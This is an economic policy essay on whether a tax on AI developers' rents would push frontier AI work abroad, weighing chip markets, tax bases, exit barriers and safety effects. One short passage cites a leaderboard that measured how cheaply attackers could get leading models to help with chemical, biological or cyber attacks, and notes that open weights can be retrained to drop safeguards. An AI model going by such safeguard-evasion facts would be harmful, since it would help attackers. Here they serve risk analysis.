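Comparing single sites could still mislead readers about the two countries' totals. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centers, only three of which are Chinese, account for about 27 percent of deployed AI compute. Most chips are at smaller sites. China's 10 percent share of all AI compute is therefore a better guide to what Chinese developers have overall than Horinger, which better indicates what one of them could use at a single site.

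### A Chinese laboratory that catches up

The more realistic danger is that Chinese developers gain on American ones without anybody moving, because they get more compute or because a tax slows their American competitors.

China can't quickly make up for its lack of American chips. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei's output is 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter export controls, but the figure it cites agrees with Epoch AI's. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11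 percent of Nvidia's.

Chinese developers have made up part of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which the November rule is meant to stop. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, releases a major model about every six months but expects to need a year or longer without overseas compute. This is one company's reported forecast, and Moonshot might find other ways to save compute. But if the forecast is even roughly right, American chip policy affects Moonshot far more than an American tax on rents is likely to.

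Loosening the export controls would have an even larger effect, because it could give China more chips than any plausible rent tax would free. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 sites like Horinger.

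A tax that slowed American developers could also shrink their lead over Chinese developers, even if Chinese progress stayed the same. If the lead is eight months and the tax delays the next American model by one month, the lead falls to seven months, although Chinese developers have done no additional research and the leakage rate is zero.

Slower American progress might also slow Chinese developers, because some of them train their models on answers from American models, a technique called distillation. The Business Times reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has delayed its next flagship model partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI would also have less to learn from if American models improved more slowly. This would be negative leakage, as with the multinationals whose foreign operations shrank along with those at home.

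### Where the chips go if taxed companies buy fewer

Displacement can also happen through the chip market, the counterpart of the fuel market in carbon leakage.

Suppose chipmakers can produce 100 chips this year. Without a tax, American companies buy 75, companies in other untaxed countries buy 15, and Chinese companies rent 10 through data centers abroad. A tax on AI revenue then leads American companies to buy 10 fewer. The price falls until the other companies take those 10 chips, in this example in proportion to what they already had.

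| Buyers | No tax | Revenue tax | Revenue tax, with Chinese use capped at 10 | Pure rent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| Companies in other countries | 15 | 21 | 25 | 15 |
| Chinese companies | 10 | 14 | 10 | 10 |

All 10 chips end up abroad whether or not export controls cap Chinese companies at the number they already use, so the leakage rate is 100 percent either way. Chinese companies gain 4 of the chips without the cap, but all 10 go to other countries with it.

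A pure rent tax, such as a cash-flow tax, doesn't change the most a company would pay for a chip. Suppose a chip will earn $60,000 over its life, in today's money and after running costs. Without a tax, the company would pay up to $60,000 for it. A 50 percent cash-flow tax takes half of the earnings, but the company also deducts the chip's price, which cuts its tax bill by half the price. The company therefore still breaks even at $60,000.

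A tax that only approximates a rent tax could reduce chip purchases by making them harder to finance. Suppose American companies can borrow enough for 65 of their 75 chips and have to pay for the other 10 out of last year's rents. If a windfall tax takes half of those rents and gives no immediate deduction for new chips, the companies can afford only 5 of the 10, and the remaining 5 go to other buyers. A true cash-flow tax would also take half of the rents, but the government would bear half the price of each new chip, so the companies could still buy all 10.

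American companies could also keep buying 75 chips but put 10 of them in Finland. Foreign competitors would gain nothing, but the compute from those 10 chips would be abroad. A rent tax could cause this if it exempted profits from foreign data centers.

### Is the supply of chips really fixed?

The example depends on chipmakers producing 100 chips regardless of demand. That is nearly true over a few months, since a new chip factory takes years to build. Over several years, chipmakers would respond to weaker American demand by expanding more slowly. If they produced 95 chips instead of 100, only 5 of the 10 would reappear abroad and the leakage rate would be 50 percent. With sales of compute growing as fast as You estimates, chipmakers constantly decide how much to expand, so the rate should fall well below 100 percent within a few years.

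Data centers can switch to new customers quickly, as recent events show, although in the opposite case, where American policy excluded Chinese buyers. Early in November 2026, Chinese companies were already hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they expected new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). After the rule appeared, data centers in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their capacity to American ones, according to the head of Liquid Compute, which is building an exchange for computing capacity, in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

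The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to Liquid Compute's index. The rule may have contributed by freeing capacity for other buyers, but prices had already started to fall in October, before the rule. Even after the decline, they were 58 percent higher than a year earlier. With demand that strong, chips that taxed companies gave up would probably sell without much of a discount.

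Nvidia, like governments, restricts who gets those chips. It has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). It also temporarily suspended shipments to partners in Southeast Asia after the November rule, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. While these limits hold, chips displaced by an American tax would mostly go to allied countries or back to American companies that the tax doesn't cover. Smuggling and unlicensed rentals would let some through, so the cap in the example is stricter than any real one.

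### If Britain or France adopted the tax

The United States is the obvious destination for a laboratory leaving a smaller country. A laboratory that left London or Paris would pay lower federal tax on its profits and would be in the country with most of the world's AI compute, far more capital and many people to hire from competing laboratories. It would also not have to worry about losing access to American chips.

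In the earlier example of a cluster, a laboratory earned a rent of 80 by itself and another 2 for every other laboratory in the same country. A lone French laboratory would earn 80 at home. If it joined eleven laboratories in the United States, it would earn 102 and keep about 81 after tax at 21 percent. It would therefore be slightly better off in the United States even if France didn't tax it at all.

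France does have an AI developer, Mistral, so the example must leave out some strong ties. Some researchers want to live in Paris, and some European governments and companies want a supplier that isn't American. These customers buy from Mistral partly because it is French, and it would lose some of them by moving. The rent it earns from them is location-specific, and France could tax that rent more safely than rent from customers who only want the best model.

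A British tax would raise a different problem, because the country's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Britain can tax the profit Google reports there, but much of the rent from DeepMind's models may appear in the American parent's accounts. Google could respond to a British rent tax by reporting even less profit in Britain, or by hiring its next researchers in California. It already has offices there, so it would avoid most of the costs a French company would face in setting up a new laboratory.

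The geopolitical part of the leakage argument is much weaker for Britain and France. Research that left either country would probably move to an ally's companies, which are already ahead, so China would gain little. Both governments would still have reason to object, because they would lose tax revenue and skilled jobs and depend even more on American companies for a technology they want to be able to build themselves.

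## What one country can do alone to limit leakage

A government acting alone can tax something that companies can't easily move, or it can make moving harder. The first approach depends on which activity or asset the government taxes, known as the tax base. Sweden and Britain both taxed share trading in the 1980s, but they chose different bases, and Sweden lost much of its trading to London.

### Two taxes on share trading

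In January 1984, Sweden began taxing each purchase and sale of shares at 0.5 percent. It doubled the rate in July 1986, so buying a share and later selling it cost 2 percent in tax. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that a large part of the trading then moved to London.

Share trading was easy to move abroad because Sweden taxed the services of Swedish brokers, according to *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994). A foreign investor could avoid the tax by buying the same shares through a broker in London. In 1988, only 27 percent of trading in Ericsson, the most actively traded Swedish company, took place in Stockholm. Across the large companies with available data, Stockholm's average share of trading fell from 61 percent in 1988 to 52 percent in 1991, the year Sweden abolished the tax.

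These figures don't measure leakage, because some of the trading would have happened in London anyway and the data begin only in 1988. Stockholm's average share recovered to just 56 percent in 1992. Either the tax was not the main reason for trading in London, or the business was slow to come back.

The records of large American institutions are better evidence. In 1987 they paid an average of 1.36 percent in tax to buy and later sell a Swedish share. By 1990 they paid 0.26 percent, although the legal rate was still 2 percent. They traded Swedish shares about as much as before, so most of the trading Sweden lost had moved abroad rather than stopped.

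Britain charges stamp duty, at 0.5 percent since 1986, on the registration of a new owner of a British share, regardless of where the buyer lives or which broker arranges the trade. The same American institutions paid close to the full rate, and the duty raised £830 million in the 1992–93 fiscal year.

Some investors used depositary receipts, which are certificates a bank issues against British shares it holds. The receipts can change hands without a change in the register, so Britain charged three times the normal rate when shares went into such a scheme. In late 1992, the receipts accounted for 16 percent of trading in British shares. Stamp duty also discouraged trading. Campbell and Froot calculate from other economists' estimates that turnover was less than half of what it would have been without the duty.

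A tax on data centers resembles the Swedish tax because developers can avoid it by buying the same computing abroad. The British tax worked better because nobody can own a British share without using the British register. AI has no such register, but the US government controls companies' access to American customers.

Sweden's tax on bond trading, which took effect in 1989, failed in another way. The finance ministry expected 1,500 million kronor a year and collected about 50 million. Hardly any of this trading went abroad, because investors switched to similar Swedish contracts that the tax didn't cover. AI customers could similarly avoid a tax by running an open-weight model instead of buying a taxed service.

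### What a company would have to move

A source-based tax applies where a company does its work, a residence-based tax where the company or its owners have their legal home, and a destination-based tax where its customers are. Suppose an American AI developer sells $10 billion of services a year, including $4 billion to American customers. It spends $5 billion, all in the United States, and the other $5 billion is economic rent. The table shows how much American tax it would owe at 30 percent if its sales and costs stayed the same wherever it moved.

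| Annual tax, in billions of dollars | Nothing moves | Research and chips move | Only the legal home moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-based rent tax | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Residence-based rent tax | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Destination-based rent tax, by share of sales | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Destination-based cash-flow tax | −0.3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

The developer could also avoid the source-based tax by shifting profits abroad without moving any research. A residence-based tax that covers the profits of foreign subsidiaries prevents this.

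A government can also tax an AI developer's shareholders. American shareholders would have to emigrate to avoid the tax, and even then they might still owe it, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. But the tax would not cover foreign shareholders, who may own a large part of a leading developer.

The destination-based rent tax in the table applies to 40 percent of the developer's rent because 40 percent of its sales are to Americans. Many American states already divide corporate profits by sales in this way. The developer could avoid the tax only by giving up its American customers and the $2 billion of rent it earns from them. But this method gives companies a slight reason to charge American customers more, because each extra American sale makes more of their worldwide rent taxable.

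The main drawback for the United States is that exports go untaxed, so the tax raises $0.6 billion instead of $1.5 billion. It would need a rate of 75 percent to raise the full $1.5 billion. A country with many AI users but no frontier developer would give up almost no revenue by choosing this tax, since a source- or residence-based tax would raise almost nothing from frontier AI there.

The United States could also combine two tax bases by taxing American companies on all their rents and foreign companies on the rents they earn from American customers. A developer that moved everything abroad would still owe $0.6 billion a year, so leaving would save it $0.9 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

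A destination-based cash-flow tax covers sales to customers at home, exempts exports, and allows deductions only for spending at home. In the example, the developer subtracts $5 billion of American costs from $4 billion of American sales, and the government pays it $0.3 billion. If the developer moved its research and chips abroad, it would lose the deductions and owe $1.2 billion. Economists including Auerbach and Devereux have recommended this tax for whole economies. House Republicans proposed one in 2016 but dropped it the next year after retailers and other importers objected.

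If the tax covered the whole economy, the dollar should rise until this incentive to stay disappeared. At a rate of 30 percent, the dollar would have to rise by about 43 percent, which would make American researchers as expensive after the deduction as foreign ones. A tax on AI companies alone would hardly affect the dollar, so it would subsidize AI research at home and AI exports, and other governments would probably challenge it under trade rules. It would also pay the successful exporters whose rents it was supposed to tax.

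### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage added to what a customer pays for a model's tokens. The country where the company bills the user would collect the tax, so moving the data center or the laboratory would not change which country collects it.

They would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business provides to another would be exempt. This follows the usual economic advice against taxing what businesses use in production. But it leaves much of what AI companies sell untaxed, including many of the tokens a business might use to replace staff.

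Companies could report fewer tokens than they sell, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to check the numbers. Auditors would first try to verify the count from outside the model. If that failed, they would assume an average figure for that kind of model, and as a last resort inspect the model itself. The first two methods don't work reliably yet. Small countries face a further problem, because the cloud provider is often abroad too. Checking the bill would be simpler than checking the tokens. Many countries already collect value-added tax on digital services from foreign sellers, and they could apply a higher rate to AI.

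Like the tax in Casar's bill, this isn't a rent tax. Irwin and colleagues expect providers to pass some of the cost on to users, as importers do with tariffs, and worry that people on tight budgets would stop using AI. Customers who run open-weight models on their own computers would pay nothing. Finding them would take a lot of surveillance for a sales tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

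Governments outside the United States also have to consider retaliation. When several of them taxed the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, the United States threatened tariffs on any country that kept its tax. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

A country could instead tax its own AI companies and add a charge on imported AI services, much as the EU pairs its carbon price with a border charge. The EU can estimate the carbon a foreign mill released in making a ton of steel, but no similar figure exists for the rent in a foreign AI service, and calculating it would require the seller's worldwide accounts.

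Governments would be tempted to charge foreign developers a percentage of their sales instead. If home developers' rents were half of their sales, a 30 percent rent tax would equal 15 percent of sales. A foreign company whose rent was only 10 percent of its sales would earn less than its normal return if it paid 15 percent. The charge would then protect home companies from competition, raise prices for businesses that use AI, and give other governments a reason to retaliate.

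### Inversions and exit taxes

A company can avoid a residence-based tax by moving its legal home abroad, unless the rules on such moves prevent it. In a corporate inversion, a foreign company becomes the parent of an American one, and the American company's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the new parent. An AI company in California could do this without moving its researchers, chips or executives.

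Congress restricted inversions in 2004. If the former shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new parent, and the group has no substantial business in the parent's country, the United States taxes the new parent as an American company. If they own between 60 and 80 percent, the parent counts as foreign but the group loses some of the tax benefits. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, which was legally based in Ireland, after the Treasury tightened the rules.

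The 80 percent limit is harder to get around when a company is very valuable. To bring its shareholders' stake in the merged company below 80 percent, a laboratory worth $1 trillion would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $250 billion, and few foreign companies are that large.

Senator Sanders's bill, which would take half the shares of large AI companies for a public fund, is stricter. According to the U.S. Senate summary, a company that moved its legal home would still owe the tax if its management and control remained in the United States, or if a majority of its shareholders stayed the same. To avoid the tax, the $1 trillion laboratory would therefore need a partner worth at least as much as itself and would have to move its top management abroad. The tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law, leaving little time for either.

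Inversion rules apply to companies that start out American. Founders who expected a heavy tax could register their company in Canada from the beginning and still do much of their early work in San Francisco. Britain is better protected against this because it also treats a company as resident if its central management is in Britain.

An exit tax discourages a company from leaving by taxing it as if it had sold the assets it takes with it. Suppose a developer spent $2 billion on a model and the rights are now worth $50 billion. If it moves those rights abroad, a 21 percent exit tax on the $48 billion gain comes to about $10 billion. Sweden had a crude version in the 1980s, when it charged residents who moved money offshore three times the tax on buying and selling a share.

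In the earlier formula, the cost of moving became trivial relative to a company's rents as they grew, but an exit tax would grow with them. An exit tax of 20 percent of the rent a company could earn abroad would raise the highest safe home rate from 45.5 to 59.5 percent for the company with a rent of 100, and from 41 to 55 percent for the company with a rent of 1,000.

The difficulty with an exit tax is valuing what leaves. As with royalties, there is no market price, so the company and the tax authorities could disagree by tens of billions of dollars. The tax also gives a young company another reason to leave early, because if it leaves later, it may owe a large sum on gains it hasn't yet received in cash.

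### Could the president stop a laboratory from leaving?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could block a departure without asking Congress. It considers a company that wants to escape the US government's power altogether and would therefore have to move its chips, employees, money and models.

The president could stop all of these except the employees. Taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, and the president can decide which exports need a license. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and Redwood expects that the loss of control over frontier AI would qualify. Violating export controls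 or the act can lead to prison.

An AI company couldn't easily leave in secret, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. It would also need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. If it abandoned its American assets and started again abroad, the US government could press chipmakers not to supply it, since they depend on American equipment and software. International banks that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would also refuse to serve it. Redwood concludes that AI companies can't credibly threaten to leave as a way to prevent regulation.

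This argument is strong when an existing laboratory leaves suddenly and completely. A company that only wants to lower its taxes has less drastic options, such as changing its legal home or transferring the rights to its models. The president could still try to block such a transaction, but would find it harder to call it an emergency. Inversion rules and exit taxes are better suited to these moves.

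A laboratory could also leave gradually, by hiring its next researchers in Toronto and building its next data centers in Finland. Redwood expects a government backlash against this too. But if a developer's purchases grew as fast as the market and all its new chips went abroad, about 60 percent of its compute would be outside the United States after one year, even if it moved none of its existing chips. The government would have to stop ordinary expansion abroad to prevent that.

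New companies are even harder to stop. Redwood accepts that its measures probably wouldn't prevent individuals from leaving with their own money, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so a group of researchers can evidently build a frontier laboratory, although Anthropic had American chips and investors. The US government could withhold chips from a similar company in Canada, but that would mean punishing a foreign start-up and quarreling with an ally, which seems much less likely than action against a large American laboratory that tried to leave.

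Courts might also limit the emergency powers. They have ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed under the same law. Redwood points out that those were taxes, whereas blocking a laboratory's departure would be a prohibition, and the distinction is reasonable because the law expressly allows the president to block transactions. But the law also exempts "informational materials," and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to stop the government from restricting TikTok. A laboratory could argue that its model files fall under the exemption, and that a company reacting to an American tax isn't a threat from abroad.

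A president who opposed the tax Congress passed might not want to use these powers, and might be happy to see companies leave in protest. Redwood thinks this is unlikely because support for keeping AI in the United States is strong in both parties.

Britain and France have far less leverage of this kind. Neither country controls the chip supply or can cut a company off from dollar banking. A destination-based tax would suit them better, provided they could withstand American retaliation.

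### Keeping data centers at home

On November 20, 2026, Trump said that American technology companies that build AI data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax," as Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no rate or enforcement details, and said he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan. He said China would otherwise "take all of them."

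In *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, Bragg (2026) points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes and that Trump didn't say whether he would ask it to. Trump would probably have a stronger legal case for refusing export licenses. In the same article, Ina Fried explains that companies often need data centers in other countries for reliability and quick responses, or because local law requires them to process data there. A penalty on every foreign data center would therefore make it harder for American companies to sell AI abroad and help their foreign competitors.

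The Biden administration had earlier adopted a looser limit on foreign sites, which the government has since rescinded. According to Redwood, the rule required companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Under such a rule, a tax could still push a good deal of computing abroad. A company with all its chips at home could install an equal number abroad, but would then have to add one at home for each further chip abroad.

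But a shortage of American sites would then slow expansion everywhere. If local opposition stopped a company from building in Virginia, it might also have to postpone a data center in Canada. The rule also covered only compute, so a company could comply with it and still move its researchers and the rights to its models abroad.

### How China reversed the sale of Manus

China has intervened against an AI company that had moved abroad. Manus, an AI agent developer that began in Wuhan and Beijing, had raised money from the American venture capital firm Benchmark. The investment led to political pressure in the United States, and Manus moved to Singapore, according to Caixin Global (2026). It moved its headquarters and core employees there in the summer of 2025 and closed its Chinese operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta bought Manus for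 about $2 billion that December.

On April 27, 2026, China's state planning agency ordered the parties to withdraw from Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. The one-line order gave no reasons (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Meta, which had already integrated Manus into its business, replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law."

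The law firm O'Melveny says the Manus case was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed deal. China also considered its controls on exports of technology and data, but those rules don't let it cancel a change of ownership. The security review let China treat Manus as a Chinese business even though it was legally based in Singapore.

China may also have had power over the founders. AFP's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) mentions media reports from March that Beijing had barred two of them from leaving the country. An American president would find it much harder to stop an executive who hadn't been charged with a crime from leaving.

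Singapore didn't object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. One of its ministers said that a technology company's home government decides whether the company may move to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A larger country that wanted its own frontier laboratory might be less willing to accept the home government's decision.

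In June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September it was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). China therefore kept Manus out of American ownership, but it intervened too late to stop the company's move to Singapore.

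Rules that took effect on July 1 are meant to stop such moves earlier. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) explains that transferring a Chinese company's core technology to a holding company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands now counts as a foreign investment, which the government can review and prohibit. The rules also forbid companies to transfer restricted technology "by means of sending technical personnel across borders," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

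The fines are modest, at most 1 percent of the investment, or $20 million for a deal the size of Manus's. The other penalties are more serious. China can confiscate the gains, ban a company from investing abroad for up to three years, and order it to sell what it has acquired.

The Manus case shows that a determined government can still exert power over a company after it has moved. It is weaker evidence of how companies respond to taxes, because Manus left China under American political pressure.

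Barriers to exit can also discourage investment before anyone tries to leave. Morgan Lewis warns that a business with an unresolved Chinese claim is harder to refinance or sell and will probably trade at a discount. Investors in American laboratories might demand a higher return if they feared similar orders from Washington. For the $10 billion data center described earlier, raising the required return from 15 to 16 percent would add $100 million a year to the normal return and remove a third of the rent. That is less than the $150 million a 50 percent rent tax would take, but a higher required return also stops projects that were barely worth building.

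Barriers to exit also make investors more afraid of later tax increases, because companies could no longer respond by leaving. Inversion rules and exit taxes should worry investors less than emergency powers, because they can read the rules and estimate the cost before they invest.

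## Whether a shift abroad would make AI development less safe

A government that worries about safety needs to know whether a tax would push frontier AI development abroad and whether the same amount of work would be more dangerous there than at home. A shift would reduce safety if the work is more dangerous abroad, improve it if the work is less dangerous, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

### The break-even leakage rate

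Suppose a tax reduces frontier development at home by D units, and a share L of that, the leakage rate, reappears abroad. Each unit carries a risk of h at home and f abroad. The tax removes a risk of Dh at home and adds DLf abroad, so total risk changes by

D(Lf − h)

Total risk stays the same if the leakage rate, L, equals h/f. With D = 20, h = 1 and f = 2, this break-even rate is 50 percent. At a leakage rate of 30 percent, risk falls by 20 at home, but 6 units reappear abroad and add a risk of 12, so total risk falls by 8. At 70 percent, 14 units reappear abroad and add a risk of 28, so total risk rises by 8. The table shows the change for other values of f.

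| Risk per unit abroad (f) | Break-even leakage rate | Change at L = 30% | Change at L = 70% | Change at L = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safety-positive) | 200% | −17 | −13 | −10 |
| 1 (safety-neutral) | 100% | −14 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 (safety-negative) | 50% | −8 | +8 | +20 |
| 4 (safety-negative) | 25% | +4 | +36 | +60 |

The last column shows pure relocation, in which all the work reappears abroad. The change in total risk is then D(f − h), which is positive only if the work is more dangerous there. At lower leakage rates, total risk can fall even if the work that moves becomes more dangerous, because some of the work stops altogether.

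The average forecasts for carbon leakage were 14 and 27 percent. If AI development leaked abroad at those rates, foreign work would have to be roughly four to seven times as dangerous as work at home before a tax raised total risk. At the 50 percent rate that economists found when American companies moved activity between states, foreign work would have to be twice as dangerous. The evidence on state research credits suggested a rate near 100 percent, at which any extra danger abroad would raise total risk.

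The effect on safety also depends on how much home research the tax cuts. An earlier example compared a rent tax that cuts home research by 1 percent, with 80 percent leakage, to a tax that cuts it by 20 percent, with 20 percent leakage. If foreign work is twice as dangerous, the first tax raises total risk by 0.6 and the second lowers it by 12, where 1 is the risk from 1 percent of home research. A rent tax could therefore have a leakage rate well above the break-even rate and still barely affect safety.

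When the work goes to several countries, f is an average. In the earlier example of the chip market, a revenue tax led American companies to buy 10 fewer chips, and 6 of those chips went to other countries and 4 to Chinese companies. If a chip is twice as dangerous when a Chinese company has it, and as dangerous in other countries as in America, f is 1.4 and total risk rises by 4. If export controls stop Chinese companies from getting more chips, all 10 go to other countries and total risk doesn't change. If chipmakers instead respond to weaker demand by making 5 fewer chips, total risk falls by 3 even without the controls.

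Some frontier research makes models safer, but the formula counts all lost work as work that added risk. A company might cut safety-improving research first if it earns little money. If each unit of this research lowers risk by 1, then h is −1, and losing 2 units raises total risk by 2 even if nothing moves abroad.

### An attacker needs only one careless developer

Adding up risks works reasonably well for accidents that any laboratory could cause alone. If each of five laboratories has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9 percent, close to the sum of 5 percent.

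It works less well for misuse, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The research organization FAR.AI makes this argument in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading American models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards held on two models and failed at little cost on the other two.

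Suppose three equally capable models have danger levels of 1, 2 and 5, and attackers always use the most dangerous one. The overall danger is then 5, rather than the sum of 8. If a tax forces the developer of the safest model to close, the sum falls to 7 but the danger stays at 5. If the tax also helps the least careful developer a little, so that its model reaches a danger level of 6, the overall danger rises to 6 even though hardly any work has moved abroad. But the least careful developer may be one that pays the tax, in which case shrinking it would reduce the danger by more than the formula implies.

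A model without safeguards is dangerous only if it is also capable, so the risk depends heavily on how capable the best openly published model is. Anyone can download such a model and train it to ignore its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If extra chips let one of these laboratories publish a more capable model a month sooner, attackers everywhere would get it that much sooner. The same chips would add much less danger in a careful Canadian laboratory that kept its model on its own servers.

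### Is a smaller American lead a safety loss?

Many people in American politics would consider a smaller US lead over China a safety loss even if no research moved abroad. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed.

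A developer that is ahead can take longer to test its models. If an American laboratory wants to stay at least six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, an eight-month lead gives it two extra months to test a new model. The one-month delay in the earlier example would cut that to one. By the formula, risk would fall, even though the laboratory would release a less carefully tested model.

A lead can also give the rest of the world time to prepare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. If a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally capable model eight months later, software companies have eight months to fix such flaws before attackers can use that model to find them. This helps only if the leading developer restricts access to its own model in the meantime.

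Slowing the leader also has an advantage, because new dangers usually arrive with the most capable model. Suppose an American laboratory would have reached some dangerous capability in January and a Chinese one in September. If a tax delays the American laboratory until February, everyone has an extra month before the capability exists, but one month less after that before China has it too. Which month is more useful depends on what people would do with it. Governments can use the earlier month to pass laws or build up testing bodies, but software companies may need the later one, because they can't fix a flaw that nobody has found yet.

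There is also not much evidence that American developers use their lead over China to be careful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a dangerous level, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some cite competitors as the reason. They did so while American developers had an eight-month lead over China. The reason they cite supports the idea that competition makes developers less cautious, but these companies' closest competitors are mostly one another, and a tax on all American developers wouldn't change the distance between them.

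The lead also matters to people mainly concerned with who controls the technology. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" in a 2025 announcement by NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI. A government could use AI to spy on or threaten other countries even if the system worked as intended. An American official would therefore put f for China far above h, and a Chinese official would do the reverse. The formula can't settle this disagreement because they are worried about different harms.

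American AI development also extends to military uses. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models and have since sought defense work, while Alibaba and Z.ai deny American allegations of ties to the Chinese military. This makes the American lead more valuable to people who trust the US government with such systems, but gives those who don't a reason to worry less about a shift to Canada or Finland.

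### The laws a laboratory would leave behind

A laboratory that relocates takes its researchers, safety policies and models with it. If Anthropic moved from San Francisco to Toronto, its safety tests would probably stay much the same, at least at first, and the main change would be which governments had power over it. If development shifts abroad because foreign competitors grow, their safety practices matter too. The table compares the rules and practices in three places with frontier developers or close followers.

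| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | State laws, mainly on transparency; no comprehensive federal law | AI Act, with fines | Rules for public AI services; standards for AI agents in preparation |
| Outside testing | Government tests; six companies have promised outside audits | Developers must evaluate the riskiest models; regulators can request access | Safety assessments for which companies register |
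| Published safety policies | All five graded companies, including Google DeepMind | None in full from Mistral | None from the three graded companies |
| Security of model weights | In California and New York, large developers must describe their precautions | Developers of the riskiest models must protect them | Published weights need no protection from theft |
| Open models | Some developers | Many of Mistral's models | Most laboratories |

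California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover how the company uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

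New York's version is similar but stricter about deadlines. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

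Moving abroad wouldn't necessarily free a laboratory from these laws. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A laboratory in Toronto that sold its model to New York banks would still have to report incidents there. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses, regardless of where it is headquartered.

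The EU's AI Act (2024) likewise applies to developers anywhere that offer their models in the EU. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. If a laboratory already serves European customers, moving to Paris or Dubai would therefore change few of its duties under the act.

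Britain has relied less on legislation, and its AI Security Institute tests models mostly by agreement with their developers. A laboratory that moved to London would probably cooperate with the institute about as much as before. None of the developers in the Future of Life Institute's index comes from Canada, Japan, India or the Gulf, so there is little evidence of how a frontier laboratory would behave under those governments.

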